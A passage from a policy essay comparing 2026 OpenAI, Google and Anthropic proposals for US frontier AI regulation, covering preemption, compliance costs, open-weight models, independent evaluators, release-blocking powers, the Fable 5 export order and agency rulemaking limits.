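Congress could override state laws immediately, while the methods and auditors would take much longer to create. In the meantime, developers might face no working state or federal rules. OpenAI asks for preemption only with the federal framework "in place", which offers some protection. But a company could argue that the framework was in place as soon as the law took effect, even if CAISI had not tested any models. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

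The institute's criticism is fair, though OpenAI's request for preemption is only a sentence or two long. The institute expects years of lawsuits over what counts as the same risk unless Congress defines the term precisely. It also thinks some duties are ready to become law. Developers already publish frameworks and transparency reports that could serve as templates, and several laws already protect whistleblowers. Congress could pass those parts first and leave state law alone until the rest is ready.

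### OpenAI's call for capability-based rules

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on September 9 to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation before adjourning. The regulation would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, with duties proportionate to their models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted governments to agree on safety standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. He argued that laboratories should meet these standards even if doing so slowed the growth of their models' capabilities.

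That is close to a call for rules that scale with risk, but Lehane did not say which capabilities should trigger which duties. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework includes some candidates. A law could, for instance, require an outside review of safeguards before a developer releases a model at the High level, and extend the requirement to training at the Critical level. OpenAI already follows a similar sequence voluntarily, so it could presumably explain how the sequence would work as law.

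OpenAI also began backing bills. Besides the two California laws on assessors and auditors, Lehane endorsed SB 1119, which would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864, which would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines for making it to follow federal screening standards. On September 15 he supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. OpenAI had already asked for such a mandate in June, but now it backed one in a bill.

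Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it in 2025. A company can change its mind for good reasons, but OpenAI's critics also point to its president's political donations. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group he helped fund was spending on at least 48 congressional races.

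### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It would be modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and the organization could pay high enough salaries to compete for AI experts.

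Google would begin with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but calls compute alone an inadequate measure of risk. It wants FARO or a federal standards agency to promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That would tie coverage to danger more closely than a compute threshold does. But the test does not mention loss of control or automated research, so a model that could do the work of AI researchers might not be covered if its other abilities were modest.

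Each developer would publish a framework that sets stricter safeguards for higher tiers of risk, and at first would define those tiers itself. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed the framework, and could later test its models against common standards.

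Companies could respond to an auditor's findings and plan fixes before the report became final. The report would go to FARO confidentially, so the public would see less than it will under the Illinois law.

It is unclear how much of the scheme would be compulsory. Google writes that FARO "could" oversee audits and that companies "could" hire auditors. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in a short summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. FARO would be a real regulator if membership were compulsory and its rules were binding, but it would add much less to what companies already do if they could refuse the audits.

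Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, proposed his own version three weeks later. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within a few years. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that his proposed body could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, and submission would later become mandatory.

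### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both praised Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Their praise does not settle which models the body should cover or when the developers of those models should face stricter duties.

Meta refused to sign the European code, and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. These actions give some idea of which rules the two companies resist, but not of how they think binding duties should increase as models become more dangerous.

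### The proposals side by side

The table compares the OpenAI and Google proposals with Anthropic's, including the draft bill that Baker Botts summarized in November. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and run.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter duties | Capability thresholds still to be set; tests before release begin once CAISI is ready | 10^26 operations at first, then a test of dangerous capabilities; audits become stricter once common standards exist | Mainly one set of duties above compute and financial thresholds; the November outline adds capability levels, still undefined |
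| Outside evaluation | Yearly audits, CAISI tests and periodic technical assessments | Yearly audits of procedure, later of substance | Regular reviews by an independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department under the draft bill |
| State laws | Federal law overrides those on the same frontier risks | The federal government takes the lead | The draft bill overrides some; the November essay prefers mainly a federal floor |
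| Open-weight models | Duties should follow frontier capability, not openness | No separate rule | Coverage depends on compute and money |
| Penalties | Enforceable consequences, but no amounts; no blanket protection from liability | FARO enforces its rules; no amounts | Fines that grow with repeated violations and worldwide revenue; under the draft bill, a judge could halt a model |

OpenAI and Google both propose stricter oversight later, but much of it depends on institutions being ready. OpenAI's mandatory tests would wait until CAISI had the capacity to run them, and Google's tougher audits would wait for common standards. This is sensible, since an unprepared agency cannot test models well. But if Congress underfunded CAISI, or if the companies could not agree on standards, oversight would stay light however dangerous the models became. A deadline for each institution, with a simpler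 duty that applied if the deadline was missed, would reduce that risk.

The penalties are also too vague to judge. Thezvi argues that million-dollar fines would be too small for companies of this size, and that even billion-dollar fines might not be enough without a way to force compliance.

### How fixed costs favor large companies

A company that asks for regulation may want to slow its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wanted in California could create a "moat" around established companies. Developers would need more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees, which smaller ones would find harder to afford. He also said the protections might be necessary even if they created a moat.

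OpenAI made much the same point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

The institute puts the funding for CAISI in the June House draft at roughly $100 million a year and counts about five frontier developers. If a body like FARO had the same budget and five members split it equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 4% for one that takes in $500 million.

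If the members paid in proportion to revenue instead, the difference would disappear. If four companies each had revenue of $20 billion and one had $500 million, the small company would owe about $620,000 and each large one about $25 million. Google does not explain how members would divide FARO's costs, and this choice would matter a great deal to a new member.

Every developer also needs lawyers, an auditor and secure facilities, and a company with one model may have to spend nearly as much on them as a company with five. Much of the cost of monitoring, however, rises with use. A company that runs a tenth as many agents as OpenAI would need about a tenth as much computing power to monitor them, although it would still have to build the monitoring system.

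The published estimates do not show how large the burden would be. OpenAI has described its stronger safeguards as costly but has not given a dollar total. The trade group CCIA's $600 billion estimate, discussed earlier, does not measure what a frontier developer would pay to comply with a safety law.

### The exemption and the companies just above it

Supporters of these rules reply that small companies would not have to follow most of them. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane wants federal rules to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. The hypothetical start-up described earlier falls outside SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework. The complaint that rules with such thresholds would crush small start-ups is therefore mostly wrong.

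The complaint is stronger for a company about to enter the frontier tier. The Institute for Security and Technology compares OpenAI's proposed audits and pre-release tests to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter that tier. The burden on the start-up depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI specifies neither.

Suppose that companies must spend $20 million a year on compliance once their revenue reaches $500 million. A company that keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit would need another $100 million in sales to earn that money back, so it might decide to stay just below the threshold. Lawmakers could prevent this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows, or by paying for a new entrant's first evaluation. However, a phase-in based on revenue alone would miss the hypothetical research laboratory described earlier.

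That laboratory earns only $10 million a year, so $20 million in compliance costs would be twice its revenue. But those costs would be only 1% of the $2 billion it spends on research each year. Training a frontier model already requires a great deal of money, so compliance costs of this size are unlikely to be a company's main obstacle.

Delay could hurt the laboratory more. If it had to wait 30 days before releasing a model, it would spend about $164 million on research in the meantime at its usual rate. That figure overstates the loss, because some of the research would still be useful. But an established company would have older models to sell while it waited, and the laboratory might have none. A testing agency could reduce this disadvantage by letting developers submit a model before they had completely finished training it.

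### Who writes the standards

Large developers may gain more from influence over the rules than from the cost of complying with them. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that the regulated companies would help to fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. They might sincerely choose tests that suited their own methods, which a new competitor with different methods would then have to pass. Gondwe would require a majority of public-interest directors, legally mandated and independently administered funding, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between FARO and its members.

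OpenAI's plan carries a similar risk, because CAISI would develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement with the developers and use data they supplied. The institute accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final decision. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. That is reasonable on government computers, but the institute warns that it could steer agencies toward a short list of established companies. A new developer would need access to the same evaluations on the same terms.

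The Next Web objects instead that OpenAI's list covers things a well-funded laboratory already does, so the law would cost large companies little, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. That understates the burden on OpenAI, whose monitoring still had serious gaps when METR and Redwood Research examined it. A law that only required existing practices would also have some value, because companies could no longer drop them when competition increased. But it would not make the leading models any safer than they are now, and newcomers would still have to pay to comply.

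Axios found in July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman has proposed an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. Google hopes that foreign governments would accept FARO's verification of a model without checking the model again, which would save American developers from repeating the same tests in many countries. Gondwe objects that countries with little say in the standards might have to accept them even if the tests ignored local problems, such as failures in less common languages.

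### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry, because they can't monitor or recall copies of a model once they publish its weights. Other people can run those copies on their own machines and remove the model's refusals with a little further training. A company that instead sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw a model.

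The institute therefore thinks that OpenAI's incident reporting would in practice exempt open models after their release, because developers cannot see the incidents they would have to report. This would leave a gap in safety. A strict duty to monitor every use would instead make it impossible to publish a covered model legally, and so remove competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

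Lehane says safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than on being the most capable. But he expects open models to steadily approach today's frontier. A fixed compute threshold would then start to cover some of them, even if much more capable closed models existed by then.

A law could hold open and closed developers to the same standard of risk without giving them identical duties. Before publishing the weights of a covered model, a developer would have to show that the model was acceptably safe even after someone had removed its safeguards. A closed developer could also rely on monitoring and access controls. An open developer would rightly find it harder to justify releasing a dangerous model, but could publish a harmless one of any size.

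Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's next version of the FRONTIER Act would let more protective state laws stand, which would remove much of the preemption OpenAI asked for in June. The revision will test Lehane's statement in September that OpenAI would support serious proposals even when they were "not exactly what we would have designed".

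## Who would test the models, and who could stop a release?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accept that outsiders should examine frontier models, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release. Congress is considering several answers, and in June 2026 the Trump administration showed that it could stop a model without a new law.

### Four arrangements

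| | What the testers need to see | Staff and money | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests itself | Nothing new, since its staff already have access | Its own employees and budget | The developer |
| An outside evaluator reviews the developer | The models, unredacted risk reports and answers from staff | A small expert team, paid by the developer or from a shared fund | The developer, unless a law lets officials act on the findings |
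| A government body tests | The same, plus classified information and secure computers | Public employees with security clearances, paid from taxes or fees | The developer if the body only advises; otherwise officials or a court |
| The government requires a license | The same, before every covered release | Enough staff to decide on time, paid from taxes or fees | The government |

The main difference between a license and a power to block is what happens when officials do nothing. If the government has only a power to block, a company can release its model unless officials object, whereas a license requirement makes the company wait for approval. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through if it could only block releases, and delay harmless ones if it had to license them.

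Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a license for advanced models. Like the SAFE AI Act, a House draft, and the revised FRONTIER Act, it would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing the companies as well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, with reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

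Other bills deal with models already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would also require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

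### The June order against Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. DW reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

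Officials worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given the company detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

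The administration acted quickly, but Anthropic says it had to answer a concern that nobody had explained in detail. The main export control statute also exempts such decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. A new law could therefore limit the government's power over models as well as expand it, which gives developers their own reason to want one.

### Anthropic's four violations

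Anthropic offered lawmakers a set of options in June. A government agency would read the system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations, and could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The risk assessment or the evaluator found that the developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

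The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could also restrict models already in use.

Anthropic suggested several limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine:

- The agency would have to ask a court for these remedies. If a catastrophe was imminent, an order could take effect at once but lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.
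- It could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.
- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge its decisions through a fast court review.

These limits would make political favoritism harder, but they would also make the agency dependent on the evaluator. If government scientists thought a model could help someone build a virus, but the developer and its evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act on its scientists' opinion. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or saw too little. The fourth violation would also give a developer a reason never to write "significant risk" in its own report.

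Most of these remedies would take effect after a model's release, because Anthropic's framework does not require an evaluation before each release. A developer could release a model in March, receive a critical review in May and face a lawsuit in June. The ban would then apply to its next model, and the current one would stay available unless the case was extreme. Amodei described a stronger system in his accompanying essay, where the government would block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards.

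The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated is narrower. Baker Botts explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and that the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

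Court review matters because tests will produce false alarms. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and testing flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones on average, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be safe. A short provisional order followed by a quick hearing would be better than permanently banning every flagged model or waiting for certainty before acting.

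### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would have CAISI test models but not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. It accepts that OpenAI's design has a legitimate purpose, which is to prevent any single government body from censoring a product, but publishing CAISI's findings would not stop a dangerous release.

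In September, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was asking for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". That would have been a major change in its position on who decides about a release, but Lehane's text does not ask for such gates. The gate he describes is a check that OpenAI itself introduced before using Astra more widely inside the company. He also does not say which official could enforce the standards he wants for slowing or stopping development.

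The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, falls between the two companies' positions. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But it could also release the model if the government missed its deadline, which is the weakness the institute found in OpenAI's plan. Congress could at least pause the deadline whenever a developer was late in providing information.

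### What an aircraft regulator can measure

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and recommends the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulation. American law treats those three products differently. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a new drug, and an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate for each design. A carmaker certifies its own cars, and the government can order a recall later. Anthropic's June framework, which provides for lawsuits after a violation, is closer to the rules for cars.

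The FAA can certify an aircraft because engineers largely agree on what to measure. The structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load the manufacturer expects in service. For larger airliners, the manufacturer must show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual components. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

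An AI regulator cannot do the same calculation because the failures are not independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will generally work on the others. A second model that monitors the first may share some of its weaknesses.

Testing alone establishes much less. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could be 3 in 10,000, so a model that handled 100 million similar requests a day could fail on 30,000 of them. Unlike the weather that an aircraft wing must withstand, attackers would also look for the requests most likely to make the model fail.

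Agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older tests checked whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made along the way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, November 2026).

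Some parts of AI safety are easier to measure than others. A regulator could check access controls and logs. It could also test how long a skilled team takes to break a safeguard, and require a minimum time.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything itself. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the horizontal tail each time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

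The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny. An AI developer can similarly avoid scrutiny by deciding that its model falls just short of a threshold. Late changes are also a danger with AI, so an evaluator should have the right to be told about new tools or further training and to reopen its review.

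The FAA also acted too late, though it had all the legal power it needed. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and did not ground them until three days after the second crash, when China and Europe had already done so. Anthropic's framework says only that an agency "may" seek remedies. A law based on it could also specify when the agency must act.

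Congress kept delegation after the crashes but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf. A comparable rule for AI would stop a developer from choosing or dismissing the evaluators who work inside the company.

### Staff and budgets

CAISI is poorly equipped to do any of this. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year including overhead, its entire budget would pay for 33 people.

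CAISI has also lacked stable leadership and independence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had also asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money.

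The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal power over a release. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but its enforcement team has 36 people, according to The Next Web.

The United States would need about 21 full-time testers, by a rough estimate. This assumes that five developers each release four covered models a year, that six people need eight weeks to test each model, and that testers work 46 weeks a year. The testing would then take 960 person-weeks a year. If four companies each released a model in the same month, the agency would need 24 testers at once, as well as staff to examine security, risk reports and internal use. This is probably more than a center with $10 million could afford, though a national government could easily pay for it.

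Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that even $100 million a year, the sum implied by the June House draft, could be tight. Tests take relatively little computing power, but classified computing systems are expensive and the experts can earn far more in industry. The agency would also have to hire from the companies it tests, so it would need rules to keep new employees away from their former employers' models.

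Private evaluators are scarce too. The institute says a pool of outsiders qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". One organization, METR, carried out several of the reviews described earlier. Demand is about to rise because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

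The institute suggests that, because there are so few developers, government testers could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent than a new private testing industry. Gottheimer adds that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about weapons tests that depend on classified information. Private evaluators would still provide a useful second opinion, particularly if the White House controlled the government's testers.

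### Evaluator shopping

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose a dangerous model has a 70% chance of failing any one evaluator's review. If the developer must accept the first result, the model passes 30% of the time. If it can try three independent evaluators and publish the best result, the model passes about 66% of the time. An evaluator that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient.

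Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. The industry could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on a single company. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a company they have reviewed.

Good evidence for some of these remedies comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For one group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely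 report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than repeating a judgment about an AI model. If only two or three organizations are qualified, assigning them at random changes little. Ratings would help only once the agency had enough reviews to compare, so common funding and limits on changing jobs look more useful at first.

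### Who would move the tiers?

Congress could tighten the rules by passing new laws, but models would change greatly in the meantime. Anthropic suggests that agency rulemaking could extend beyond the yearly review of which developers the rules cover. The institute points out that an agency cannot simply rewrite binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision, which often takes a year or more. An agency can skip the comments for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly.

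The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give an agency. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The test is lenient, and the Court has not used it to strike down a law since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies. A law that defined catastrophic risk and required an agency to keep that risk below a stated level would probably pass.

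A vague law would be more open to challenge in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If a law mentioned only "deployment", an agency that used it to stop a training run would probably lose. Congress would therefore have to name each power it wanted the agency to use, including the power to lower a threshold as well as raise it.

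The law may also limit what a private regulator can do on its own. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the brokers' organization on which Google partly modeled its proposal, probably could not expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Google's FARO might likewise need a government agency to review any order against a model before the order took effect. Anthropic's evaluators would be less likely to face this limit, because they would only report their findings and leave the decision to an agency or a court.

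Congress could best protect the stricter tiers from legal challenge by writing them into law now and letting an agency decide when a model has reached one. The Supreme Court has accepted since the nineteenth century that a law can take effect when an official finds certain facts. The agency would still need authority to update the tests, because nobody can yet say which results should move a model into a higher tier several years from now.
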